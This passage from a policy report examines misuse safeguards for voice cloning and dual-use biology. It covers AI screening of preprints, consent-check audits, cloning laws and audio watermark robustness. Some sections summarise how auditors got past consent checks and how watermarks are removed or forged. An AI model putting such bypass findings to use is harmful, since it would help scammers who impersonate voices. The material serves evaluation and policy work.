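The 23% applies only to papers already selected for their subject, not to bioRxiv as a whole. If the rate were the same among the other 1,361 papers, the total would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints screened. This estimate assumes that the keyword search missed nothing, but Sharma and colleagues say it inevitably misses papers that describe similar work in different words.

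A paper can be flagged without being dangerous. One criterion covers any research involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so the model can flag a study of a pandemic virus for its subject alone. Of the 142 papers flagged on the pandemic criteria, 86 had no flag on any of the nine DURC criteria. The model also had to count indirect hints. In the instructions' worked example, a study comparing how H5N1 strains from humans, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters scores 3 for "enhancement", enough for a flag, on the reasoning that such a comparison implies the virus could adapt. Sharma and colleagues state that they do not consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent.

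The screening could also miss dangerous papers, because an abstract rarely includes the laboratory methods that someone would need to repeat the work.

GPT-4.1's repeated assessments did not always agree. The researchers measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, so none met the usual standard of 0.80 for reliable conclusions. Eight reached about 0.67, the minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest on ways to synthesise or acquire a dangerous agent and on details relevant to weapons, which are among the criteria closest to actual misuse.

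Changing the model made an even bigger difference. On the keyword-matched papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19. Sharma and colleagues did not check the scores against a large set of expert judgements, so nobody knows which model was more accurate. They also tested 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had not matched, which averaged 0.02. The method can evidently distinguish pathogen research from other biology, but distinguishing risky pathogen research from safe pathogen research is much harder.

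### Ways around a careful journal

*Preprinting Microbiology* argued in 2017 that preprint servers needed screening similar to that of traditional microbiology journals. Sharma and colleagues say that bioRxiv's checks still put speed ahead of detailed risk assessment. They suggest that servers let authors declare dual-use content with a tick box, and that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to researchers who have proved their identity. Like self-attestation in voice cloning, the tick box would be limited by the honesty and awareness of the person filling in the form.

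WHO brought together major publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher on 30 September 2025. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists alternative publication routes among the weaknesses they discussed, along with differing definitions of dual-use research and low awareness among researchers. Alternative routes limit what any single journal can achieve. For example, one journal rejected the smallpox paper and another published it. Measuring how often this happens would require a list of rejected papers, which journals do not normally publish.

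### What speech researchers write about misuse

For speech models, the nearest equivalent to these surveys is a count of papers that mention possible harm. Barnett (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, found 884 records from February 2018 to February 2023. After removing duplicates and off-topic papers, she read the remaining 171 in full.

| Papers | Number | Discussed a possible harm |
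|---|---|---|
| All generative audio | 171 | 16 (9%) |
| Speech | 103 | 10 (10%) |
| Text-to-speech only | 32 | 2 (6%) |

Sixteen papers mentioned harm, whereas 65% of all the papers described a benefit to society. Most of the 16 discussed harm in one to three sentences. For two of them, the developers withheld the model or code because of possible misuse. One was Guided-TTS 2, which could copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. Its developers thought people were likely to use such technology for deepfakes.

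Barnett saw a slight increase over time, but the share fell from 14% in 2020 (five of 35 papers) to about 10% in both 2021 (four of 41) and 2022 (four of 42). She classified all the papers herself, without a second reader to check her judgments. She also left out linked websites, where a developer might have explained a release decision. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it ends a few weeks after Microsoft described VALL-E.

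No comparable count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. Individual papers show the range of what researchers now write, but not how common each kind of statement is.

Some papers describe safeguards already in place. *BanglaBox* (2026), on a Bangla voice-cloning model, lists "three concrete safeguards rather than a policy disclaimer": a watermark inherited from the model it builds on, documented consent from the speakers in its recordings, and research-only terms. Only the watermark does much to protect a stranger whose voice is cloned later, because the consent and the terms concern the people who made the recordings. The developers of the Turkish service in *Alania-2* require a live reading for professional clones, but acknowledge that they have no such check for instant clones and do not yet watermark the audio.

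Other papers only recommend safeguards. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) says any release "should" document consent and consider watermarking. The ethics statement in *M5-TTS* (2026) says use of the model should require the speaker's authorisation, but proposes no technical way to enforce this. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025) only acknowledges that its system has no watermark or other way to tell fake output from real.

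*Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) answers "NA" to a required checklist question about safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data, on the grounds that the paper poses no such risks. A zero-shot system can imitate a speaker it was not trained on, which is the ability that worries other developers. The answer might be reasonable if the researchers released nothing that anyone could run, but it shows how a checklist question can be answered without much thought about misuse.

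### Little to find, or reviewers who could not see it?

Rappert asked why reviewers had found so little biology research of concern. There may have been little to find, or the reviewers may have been unable to recognise it. The counts alone are not enough to tell which. Nature Publishing Group's editors flagged 28 of 74,000 manuscripts. If none of these were false alarms, there could have been 28 worrying manuscripts, all of which the editors spotted, or 280, of which they spotted one in ten.

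The closer NIH review supports the first explanation, since it found nothing readily usable for harm even in the research the first screening had flagged. But NIH's own investigators did the review, which covered only 734 registrations.

Rappert gave several reasons to suspect the second. The US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on work likely to raise concern, yet the number of flags stayed tiny. Reviewers also judge one paper at a time, although dangerous knowledge usually builds up over many. The mousepox researchers said that work published before and after theirs also showed how to make viruses deadlier but attracted little attention.

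A third possibility is that scientists deal with some problems before a reviewer sees them. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had changed their decisions about research, such as whether to do it, whom to work with or how to communicate it. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be much lower.

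Even a reviewer who notices a risk may have no way to weigh it. Rappert pointed out that the reviewer has to estimate how likely unknown people are to use a finding in some unspecified way at some unspecified time. Reviewers usually take the benefits of research for granted but want evidence of the risks, which helps explain why so few flagged papers are rejected.

A better test would be to give independent specialists a random batch of manuscripts that journals had already passed. If they also found almost nothing of concern, the low counts would be reassuring.

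### From a written policy to less misuse

A journal's policy can directly reduce misuse only if an editor uses it to remove something that an attacker needs and cannot get elsewhere. Many of the surveyed journals have no policy, and the manuscript counts show that reviewers rarely flag a paper and almost never reject one, so the direct effect on misuse has probably been small. Policies could also lead authors to leave out risky details before submitting, but none of these studies compared authors who faced a policy with authors who did not.

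A journal's lack of a dual-use policy is not evidence of misuse. An editor without written rules can still ask a specialist for advice, and most journals never receive a paper that would help an attacker. Resnik's team recommended that more journals adopt policies, and Rappert criticised the team for not first finding out whether existing reviews had achieved anything.

Resnik has since called for journals to be more open about how they review dual-use research. If journals published yearly totals of papers flagged, changed and refused, researchers could compare journals that have policies with those that do not. If editors told researchers in confidence which papers they had refused, researchers could also measure displacement by checking where those papers eventually appeared.

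## Audits of consent checks, and the laws on cloning a voice

Companies that sell voice cloning generally forbid customers to copy a voice without permission but, like journals with dual-use policies, they may not enforce the rule. Enforcement is easier to test at a cloning service than at a journal, because anyone can open an account, upload a recording of a willing colleague and see whether the service clones the voice. Three organisations have published such tests since 2024, and all three managed to clone voices without the speaker's involvement.

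### What each kind of check establishes

Consent checks are older than today's cloning services. The Canadian start-up Lyrebird already required users to read set phrases aloud by 2019. Descript, which makes audio-editing software, bought the company that year. Services now use five main kinds of check:

| Check | What happens | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The user ticks a box, or types in the speaker's name | The user claimed to have permission | Whether the speaker knows |
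| Recorded consent statement | Someone reads a set sentence of agreement | Somebody spoke the sentence | Whether that person is the one whose voice the user will clone |
| Live prompted phrase, matched to the sample | The speaker reads a new phrase, and software compares the voice with the sample | A voice like the one in the sample spoke those words just now | What the speaker understood, and how the user will use the clone |
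| Identity check | The customer supplies a payment card or an identity document | Who the customer probably is | Whether the speaker agreed |
| List of blocked voices | Software compares the sample with voices on the list | The sample does not closely resemble anyone listed | Whether an unlisted speaker agreed |

Self-attestation, recorded statements and prompted phrases are checks that the speaker agreed to the cloning, listed from weakest to strongest. An identity check establishes who the customer is, which gives the police someone to look for after a fraud and may deter people who do not want their name attached to a clone. A list of blocked voices protects politicians and singers, but not private individuals, such as a daughter whose voice a scammer wants to copy.

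Speechify, best known for an app that reads text aloud, now uses a prompted phrase for developers who build on its service. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the developer's software sends the speaker's full name and receives a single-use phrase that soon expires. The speaker reads the phrase aloud. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words against the phrase and the voice against the sample, and makes the clone only if both match. It keeps the recording as evidence.

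This check is harder on honest users than a tick box, because the speaker has to be present and able to talk. A patient who can no longer speak cannot read the phrase, even if the family has hours of old recordings. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* also rules out permission relayed by someone else. According to *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* from ElevenLabs, one of the largest voice-cloning companies, a customer cannot make a Professional clone of another person even with that person's consent. The other person has to create and verify the clone on their own account, and can then share it.

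### Three audits

Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* covered eight services in June 2024. Most asked only for an account, an audio sample and a ticked box. Descript and Veed also made users read a script, but the reporters got round both checks. Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game companies, seemed to have a real process for verifying permission. Its customers state on a form whose voice they want and why, and Respeecher requires a signed agreement before its staff build the clone.

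Veed's co-founder called the reporters' test "an unrealistic use case", arguing that anyone intent on harm would already have used a less careful service. He may be right, but that would mean Veed's check mostly shifts misuse to other services and does little to reduce the total.

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit organisation that tests products, published an audit in March 2025. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the organisation's researchers picked six companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. They tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on each service, using publicly available recordings.

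The researchers easily defeated the consent checks on ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which relied on self-attestation. Descript and Resemble AI first required speech from the user. NBC Miami reported that the researchers easily defeated Resemble's check too, and described Descript's as the only "somewhat effective" safeguard. Proof News had already defeated Descript's check.

Companies with strict consent checks did not necessarily check their customers' identities strictly. Descript had the best consent check of the six companies but let people open an account with only a name or email address. ElevenLabs asked customers for more information about themselves but took their word that the speaker had consented.

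Consumer Reports chose the six companies for variety, so the four failures out of six do not give a failure rate for the whole market. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the audit relied partly on what companies reported about themselves, and that some did not respond. One successful attempt is still enough to establish the result for self-attestation, because a tick box has no mechanism that could catch a second attempt.

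The four companies that failed had also relied on self-attestation when Proof News tested them. About nine months of bad publicity had evidently not led any of them to add a consent check to the products the auditors tried.

The newest audit covers only Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared, describes tests of the company's consumer products. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and of a public figure who had not licensed their voice to Speechify. The product now showed a script for the speaker to read, but the testers got past this check too, and the only other safeguard was a tick box. The cloned voices then read every scam script the testers typed in, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. The federation wants regulators to act against Speechify, so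 it had a reason to look for failures, but others can repeat its tests.

### What the companies have changed

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed the complaint on 27 July. On 13 August, Speechify announced that it would retire its old consent check for developers, which had asked only for the speaker's name and email address. The new check became compulsory for every developer on 23 September. Speechify gave much less than its usual 12 months' notice, explaining that cloning without checking for consent was "a safety liability". The dates do not show that the complaint caused the change, which may have taken months to prepare.

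The new rule has two gaps. It applies to Speechify's programming interface, but the complaint was about products the company sells directly to consumers. Existing clones also still work, including any that customers made without the speaker's knowledge. Speechify separately lets developers label each request with a code for the end user, which allows the company to block one abusive user of an app without cutting off everyone else.

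ElevenLabs tightened its rules after two public embarrassments. Soon after it opened its service in January 2023, people used it to make familiar voices say hateful things. Gizmodo reported that the company acknowledged an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and considered verifying accounts or dropping the free version. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* reports that ElevenLabs blamed "free anonymous accounts" and moved cloning to its paid plans. The company conceded that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse" but said the change would make users less anonymous.

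A year later, voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice, cloned with ElevenLabs. The company banned the account. In February 2024, according to GZERO Media, ElevenLabs added a list of "no-go" voices that covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and the United Kingdom. 404 Media got around the block and cloned Biden's voice on a plan with an introductory price of $1 a month.

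ElevenLabs' *Safety* now describes a wider set of controls. The company vets customers at sign-up, blocks clones of celebrities and "other high risk voices", and requires verification for Professional clones. To verify a voice, the user has ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, and ElevenLabs compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. After five failures, the user has to ask staff to verify the voice manually.

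The *Safety* page mentions no such verification for Instant clones, which Fora Soft (2026) lists on a plan costing $6 a month. The stricter check therefore applies to the product that a scammer needs less. A Professional clone takes far more audio, which suits an actor recording audiobooks, but a scammer who has found one short video of the victim's grandson would want the Instant version. The Turkish service described in *Alania-2* divides its checks in the same way, so this may be a common commercial choice, perhaps because customers making a quick clone are probably the least willing to wait.

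Google now sells voice cloning too. Google's *Voice replication* describes a Gemini API feature that gives developers either a lasting ID for the copied voice or a key to store themselves. In 2025, Google's separate cloud service, Instant Custom Voice, required a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement and was available only to customers Google had approved. These requirements may not apply to the Gemini feature.

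For open models, Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) offers free code for a "voice consent gate". A language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words in which the speaker agrees to the use of a named cloning model. The gate opens only when speech-recognition software detects that sentence. Because some models can copy a voice from a single sentence, the consent recording can also serve as the voice sample. Using it this way removes the risk that one person consents and the software clones another. Hugging Face admits that the gate is "not foolproof". Using the gate is optional, so it mainly helps developers who already want to ask for consent.

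### The missing counts of abuse

ElevenLabs tightened its rules with a paywall in 2023, and Speechify did the same with its switch in 2026. Neither company seems to have published figures for abuse before and after the change.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to companies including ElevenLabs and Lovo to ask for numbers of this kind. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, and how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected before the clone existed and how many only afterwards. She also asked about the success rate of the "no-go" list. Neither company seems to have replied publicly.

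Even full answers could overstate how well a company's checks work, because the company can count only the attempts it detects. Suppose it detects 1,000 attempts and stops 900 of them before making a clone. It could report a success rate of 90%, but if another 1,000 attempts succeeded unnoticed, the true rate would be 45%. Auditors could estimate the share the company misses by making a known number of test attempts, with the speakers' permission, and counting how many it detects.

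Speechify's switch would suit a before-and-after study because it took effect for every developer on one day. Researchers could compare reports of abuse per 1,000 new clones before and after 23 September, both at Speechify and at a rival that had changed nothing, but only the companies have those data.

### The law in December 2026

Three legal texts and one campaign approach the problem differently. The table describes the NO FAKES bill as introduced in 2025 and the Danish government's proposal from the same year.

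| Law or proposal | Who needs consent | Who can sue | Are open-weight tools covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Anyone who makes a person's voice, real or simulated, available to the public | The person, their heirs, or a record company with exclusive rights | Only if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to make unauthorised copies |
| NO FAKES bill, US Congress | Anyone who makes a realistic digital copy of a person's voice or appearance available to the public | The person, or others who hold the rights, including some record companies | Only if someone designed or marketed the tool mainly to copy particular people without permission |
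| Danish proposal to amend copyright law | Anyone who shares a realistic digital imitation of a person with the public | The person, or their heirs for 50 years after death | No; the duty falls on whoever shares the imitation |
| UK campaign by Save Our Voices Now | The AI developer, who would have to prove consent | Everyone, as the legal owner of their voice | Unclear; the demands refer to platforms |

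The United States has no general federal right to one's own voice. Consumer Reports' *Tell FTC to protect everyone from AI voice deepfakes* (2025) noted that no federal law specifically prohibited copying a voice without consent. The NO FAKES bill would create such a right, and Fora Soft described it as still advancing through Congress in November 2026. Under the bill, a licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no longer than ten years. A spoken sentence agreeing to the use of a particular model would not obviously meet these requirements.

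Denmark's government planned for its law to take effect on 31 March 2026. Its proposal allowed parody and satire, and the final text could differ in other respects.

The law firm CMS explains that in the United Kingdom, owning a recording or a trade mark does not give a person ownership of the sound of their voice. The government had announced a consultation on digital replicas for the summer of 2026. Save Our Voices Now wants a statutory right to one's own voice, enforceable against any platform that serves British users, wherever it is based.

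The campaign's demand that developers prove consent could change what companies do more than the right itself would. A singer who finds a clone of her voice on a website may not know who made it or what they told the service. If the developer had to prove consent, a tick box would be poor evidence because it records only what the user claimed. A recording of the speaker reading a prompted phrase would be much better, so companies would have a commercial reason to adopt that check.

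A developer who publishes weights could not meet such a burden, since it never sees the clones that other people make. If the rule were applied strictly, it might stop British developers from publishing cloning models at all. The American texts avoid this problem because they exempt most general-purpose tools in practice: a model that can narrate audiobooks or restore a patient's speech has obvious lawful uses. Sometimes there is also nobody left to sue, because the developer has closed while its model remains in use. In 2024 Proof News reported that Coqui, the company behind the open model XTTS v2, appeared to be shutting down, but developers were still comparing new models with XTTS v2 in 2026.

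These laws also fit telephone fraud awkwardly. They mostly concern voices made available to the public, and a scammer who plays a clone to one person over the phone has not clearly done that. They give a claim to the person whose voice was copied, while the person who lost the money has to rely on fraud law. The laws suit performers better, because the main harm to performers comes from open publication of their cloned voices.

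Other cases rely on older law. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify's weak checks are unfair and deceptive under consumer-protection law, and violate the ELVIS Act and digital-forgery statutes in Pennsylvania and Washington State. It expects Speechify to invoke the federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, and argues that this shield does not apply because Speechify's own software creates the audio. Two voice actors sued Lovo in New York, alleging that the company had used their voices without permission. The Duquesne University School of Law reports that the court dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A consent check on customers would not have helped these actors, because their complaint is about the company's own conduct.

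### Consent in medical research

Biomedical researchers face a stricter process. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. The board reads the plan and the consent form and can refuse a study even if every participant would have agreed to it. Participants learn what the researchers intend to do and can withdraw later.

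A cloning service usually checks consent once, using software that takes a few seconds. The company that runs the check earns money when the customer passes. Nobody asks what the clone is for, and the speaker may have no simple way to withdraw consent. Respeecher's procedure is much closer to a review board's, since staff learn the purpose and obtain a signed agreement before they start. Consumer Reports wanted other companies to consider similar supervision.

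Human review of every request is hard to scale. If a service received 100,000 requests a month and each took ten minutes to review, it would need roughly 100 full-time reviewers. A film studio can absorb the cost and delay, but someone paying $6 a month would probably go elsewhere. A company could instead reserve human review for cases that software handles badly, such as a patient who can no longer read a phrase aloud.

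Medical review boards exist mainly to protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which is partly why dual-use research needed separate oversight. Similarly, voice consent protects the speaker directly, but it protects the person who answers a fraudulent call only when the fraud depends on copying someone who would have refused.

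Many frauds do not require cloning a particular person's voice. Hassan's letter describes scammers who use AI voices to pose as bank employees, officials or romantic partners, and a stock voice is enough for these roles.

### Casual and determined users

Consent checks probably stop some casual abuse. The people who misused ElevenLabs in early 2023 had free, anonymous accounts, and many were apparently making offensive jokes. Someone with little at stake may well give up when a service asks for a payment card or a live recording. Spoken checks should discourage more of these users than a tick box does, because uploading a clip from social media, the easiest kind of misuse, no longer works on its own.

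But nobody has measured this. The auditors were trained, patient and trying to succeed, so they resemble determined attackers more than casual abusers. A better test of casual abuse would be to recruit ordinary people, assign them at random to services with different checks, and give each person half an hour to clone a consenting stranger's voice from a short clip. The share who gave up on each service would be a direct estimate of how many casual users its check stops.

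Determined users can switch to other tools, and the audits suggest that some could get through the stronger checks anyway. The number who do either is unknown. In most of the cases Brookman described to the Senate, the fraudsters used commercial tools, often free or very cheap, rather than building their own. The Biden call came from a paid ElevenLabs service a year after the company introduced its paywall.

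Criminals may therefore choose the most convenient tool over the most permissive one. If so, a check at a large company could prevent more misuse than you would expect from the supply of open models, at least until the alternatives become as easy to use. Speechify's new rule for developers may help in this way, although a criminal can switch to another hosted service just by opening a new account.

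## Watermark experiments and watermark mandates

Unlike a consent check, a watermark is useful only after someone has cloned a voice, when a bank, platform or investigator runs the matching detector and acts on the result. Engineers have tested the detectors extensively, but mostly on clean recordings that they altered in the laboratory. A scam call distorts the audio much more than those alterations do.

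### How a mark gets into the audio and out again

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta whose code anyone can download. One of its two neural networks, the embedder, takes finished speech and produces a very quiet sound of the same length, which the software adds to the speech. The added sound is strongest where the speech is strongest, because people rarely notice a faint sound that coincides with a louder one of similar pitch. In a listening test, marked clips scored 77 out of 100 for quality and untouched recordings scored about 80, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

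The detector then scores the audio 16,000 times per second. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the mark is to be present at that instant. The software averages the scores and flags the clip if the average passes a threshold, normally 0.5. Because every instant has its own score, the detector can also find one second of cloned speech inside a ten-second recording, which is useful when someone has changed a single word in a genuine interview.

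Meta's researchers trained the two networks together on 4,500 hours of speech. The training software marked each clip, removed the mark from random stretches, and distorted the audio with noise, filters or changes of speed. It then adjusted both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and keep the mark inaudible.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values. That is plenty for labelling versions of a model, but a company with a million customers would need at least 20 bits to give each one a number. San Roman and colleagues tested how well the message identifies its source after various edits. With 10,000 possible sources, AudioSeal identified the right one for 56% of clips. Among the clips it detected, it identified the wrong one about 12% of the time, so an investigator who relied on the message alone would sometimes accuse an innocent customer.

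SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for audio, images, video and text. MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026) reports that, by Google's count in May 2026, SynthID had marked 60,000 years' worth of audio. The technical paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image version, which Google's researchers tested with thresholds set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

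### The arithmetic of false alarms

Some systems detect a watermark by decoding a 16-bit message from the audio and comparing it with the one they expect. The software outputs 16 bits even when the audio is unmarked. If each bit is like a fair coin toss, all 16 match by chance for about 1 in 65,536 (2^16) unmarked clips.

A detector that insists on a perfect match will miss marks that noise has damaged, so engineers usually tolerate a few errors. There are 16 ways to get exactly one bit wrong and 120 ways to get exactly two wrong. Allowing up to two errors therefore raises the number of acceptable messages from 1 to 137, and the false-alarm rate to 137 in 65,536, or about 0.2%. Allowing a third error raises it to about 1.1%. For a message of k bits with up to w errors, the formula is:

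false-alarm rate = [C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,w)] / 2^k

Here C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k.

The coin-toss assumption can fail badly. San Roman and colleagues ran the detector for an older watermark, WavMark, on 10,000 unmarked clips and found that its output was biased towards 0. If, for example, each bit of a detector's output had a 60% chance of being 0, an expected message of all zeros would match by chance about once in 3,500 clips, 18 times as often as the formula predicts.

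AudioSeal's own detection score does not depend on the message, so no formula gives its false-alarm rate. Engineers have to measure it on real recordings, and the result depends on which recordings they use. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, set AudioSeal's threshold so that it flagged no more than 1% of a sample of unmarked machine-made speech. At that threshold, it flagged 4.3% of unmarked human recordings. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis by one of AudioSeal's developers, recommends using the system to pick out suspicious clips for a closer look, not as proof that a clip is fake or authentic.

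Even a low false-alarm rate is a serious problem when almost all the audio being checked is genuine. In an invented example, a bank receives a million calls a day, 100 of them from fraudsters using a watermarked clone. A detector that catches 80% of the clones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would raise 80 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the alerts would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 65,536, there would be only about 15 false alerts, and 84% of alerts would be real, provided the stricter detector still caught as many clones. San Roman and colleagues calculate that a social media platform handling a billion clips a day would have to review a million of them by hand at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

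On a long call, the bank could reduce false alarms by requiring the same message to appear in two separate stretches of speech. If the errors in the two stretches are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per stretch falls to about four in a million.

A large number of voice companies, however, makes checking for watermarks harder, because each detector normally finds only its own company's mark. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a general detector meant to recognise any watermark. Given one marked and one unmarked clip, both from sources it had not trained on, the detector ranked the marked clip higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank would therefore have to run a separate detector for each voice company. If it ran 20, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 0.2%, about 4% of genuine calls would set off at least one.

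### Compression, noise and filters

Ordinary compression does little harm to a good watermark. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tested AudioSeal and WavMark on 2,000 three-second clips of people reading English aloud. They recorded separately whether the detector found the mark and whether it also read all 16 bits correctly:

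| What happened to the clip | AudioSeal: mark found | AudioSeal: full message read | WavMark: mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC compression at 64 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Echo | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| White noise, 20 decibels below the speech | 52.0% | 34.8% | 6.6% |
| Loss of sound below 1.5 kHz | 76.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
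| Neural codec at 24 kilobits per second | 100% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Neural codec at 6 kilobits per second | 60.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

The message a watermark carries is much more fragile than the mark itself. After clips lost their low frequencies, AudioSeal still identified three-quarters of them as machine-made, but could almost never identify which version had made them. That is enough for a platform that only wants to label synthetic speech, but police looking for the customer who made a clip need the message.

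A neural codec compresses speech into a short series of codes, from which a network rebuilds the sound. It keeps what a listener would notice and discards the rest, which can include an inaudible watermark. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, several conventional watermarks were almost perfectly detectable at first but nearly undetectable after a single pass through one such codec. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports the same weakness in tests on 200 marked clips, where detection fell at low bitrates although the speech mostly still sounded good.

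Lee and colleagues built a watermark called Redwing, which slightly biases the codes a speech model chooses as it generates speech, instead of adding a sound to the finished audio. Codecs often swap one code for another that sounds similar, so Redwing treats similar codes alike. With the false-alarm rate calibrated at 1%, the detector still found 80.7% of the marks after eight passes through the speech model's own codec, compared with 8.3% for an older method of marking codes. Redwing does worse than conventional marks on some simpler edits, such as cropping, and nearly all its misses on unaltered audio came from answers of four seconds or less. Short clips matter because a scammer posing as a relative may need only a sentence or two in the cloned voice before someone else takes over the call.

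Published results for the same watermark can disagree. San Roman and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for AudioSeal on speech played 25% faster, while *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that background noise and changes of speed greatly reduced detection. Different detection thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. San Roman and colleagues chose the most accurate threshold for each edit separately, which a bank could not do because it would not know how the audio had been edited. The later paper kept the default threshold of 0.5, but it tested clips from AudioGen, a model that generates sound effects, which may behave differently from speech. Brulec and colleagues used AudioSeal's standard detector on speech and found the mark in only about half of the noisy clips, which supports the later paper's finding on noise.

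### Telephone calls and re-recordings

A traditional phone call carries 8,000 audio samples per second, half the rate AudioSeal was designed for, so it loses everything above 4 kHz. The network also compresses the speech, drops fragments of it and may suppress background noise.

Liu, Nikolic and Cernak (2026), in *CochlearMark*, tested five watermarks on simulated versions of these steps, using 6,964 four-second clips of speech, music and everyday sounds. They report that their own mark remained about as detectable as the others, including AudioSeal, under most edits. This is encouraging, but they applied each edit separately, and a real call combines several. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CallShield*, consider AudioSeal and similar systems unsuitable for live calls because those systems need more than a second of audio at a time and a higher sampling rate.

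Rabhi and colleagues designed a mark for the telephone instead. It carries one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, and the receiving phone reads more than 90% of the bits correctly under common telephone distortions. At 90% accuracy per bit, a 16-bit message would arrive intact only about 19% of the time, so the system adds error-correcting codes and repeats failed messages. This brings its overall success rate above 95%. The exchange takes 63 seconds on average.

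CallShield marks genuine callers rather than clones. A bank and its customer agree on a secret key in advance, and the bank's phone system uses the key to prove the bank's identity during the call. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach without a shared key. The caller's smartphone sends out ultrasound, picks up the echoes from the moving mouth and jaw, and mixes a pattern based on those echoes into the speech. Both phones need the same app. After the standard compression for landline calls, the detector found 98% of the marks but had a false-positive rate of 19%, far too high for a bank to rely on.

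Marking genuine callers works whatever software the fraudster uses, which avoids the biggest weakness of marking clones. But a missing mark is weak evidence of fraud until most honest callers have one, because a grandson who hasn't installed the app will also call without a mark.

Playing a clip aloud and recording it again is harder on a mark than compression. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, and none of the nine survived everything. Their re-recording test gave these detection rates:

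| Distance from loudspeaker to microphone | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.07% | 100% |
| 2.5 metres | 1.25% | 0% |
| 5 metres | 4.36% | 0% |

AudioSeal oddly improves slightly with distance, but all three of its rates are too low to be useful. Re-recording is common in fraud cases. A victim who puts a suspicious call on speakerphone and records it with a second device may give the police a clip with no readable watermark, even if the fraudster's tool added one.

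### Deliberate removal and forgery

People who try to remove a watermark often succeed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a freely available tool defeated all five watermarks, and Wen and colleagues identified eight new attacks that worked well against every system they studied. San Roman and colleagues found that removal gets easier the more an attacker knows about the system, and they advise companies to keep the detector's weights secret. But this secrecy makes it harder for other organizations to check audio for watermarks. A company can offer a detector on its website without revealing the weights, but a bank may not want to upload its customers' calls to another firm.

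These results apply to capable people who are trying to remove a mark. Many fraudsters will not know that their tool adds one, and watermarks may catch some of them, just as consent checks probably stop some casual users.

The opposite danger is forgery. If someone can add a company's mark to a genuine recording, a politician's real remarks may look fake. Watermarks can also mislead detectors that look for traces of synthesis instead of a mark. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) shows that a detector trained on marked fakes and unmarked human speech can learn to look for the mark. It may then pass a fake that has no mark and reject a real voice that has one. The voice company Resemble AI credits this finding to its researcher Nicolas Müller. Resemble has nevertheless made marking the default, and *The watermark can't be optional anymore, so we made it the default* reports the company's detection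 accuracy as close to 99.9%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was done to the audio first, which can move AudioSeal's detection rate anywhere from almost zero to 100%.

### Why marks bind least on open models

People who run a downloaded model can often delete the code that marks its output. The easiest mark to leave out is one that separate software, such as AudioSeal, adds after the audio is generated.

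Some open models still add a watermark by default. Chatterbox, an open-source model from Resemble, watermarks every clip it generates, so most users who never change the settings probably produce watermarked audio.

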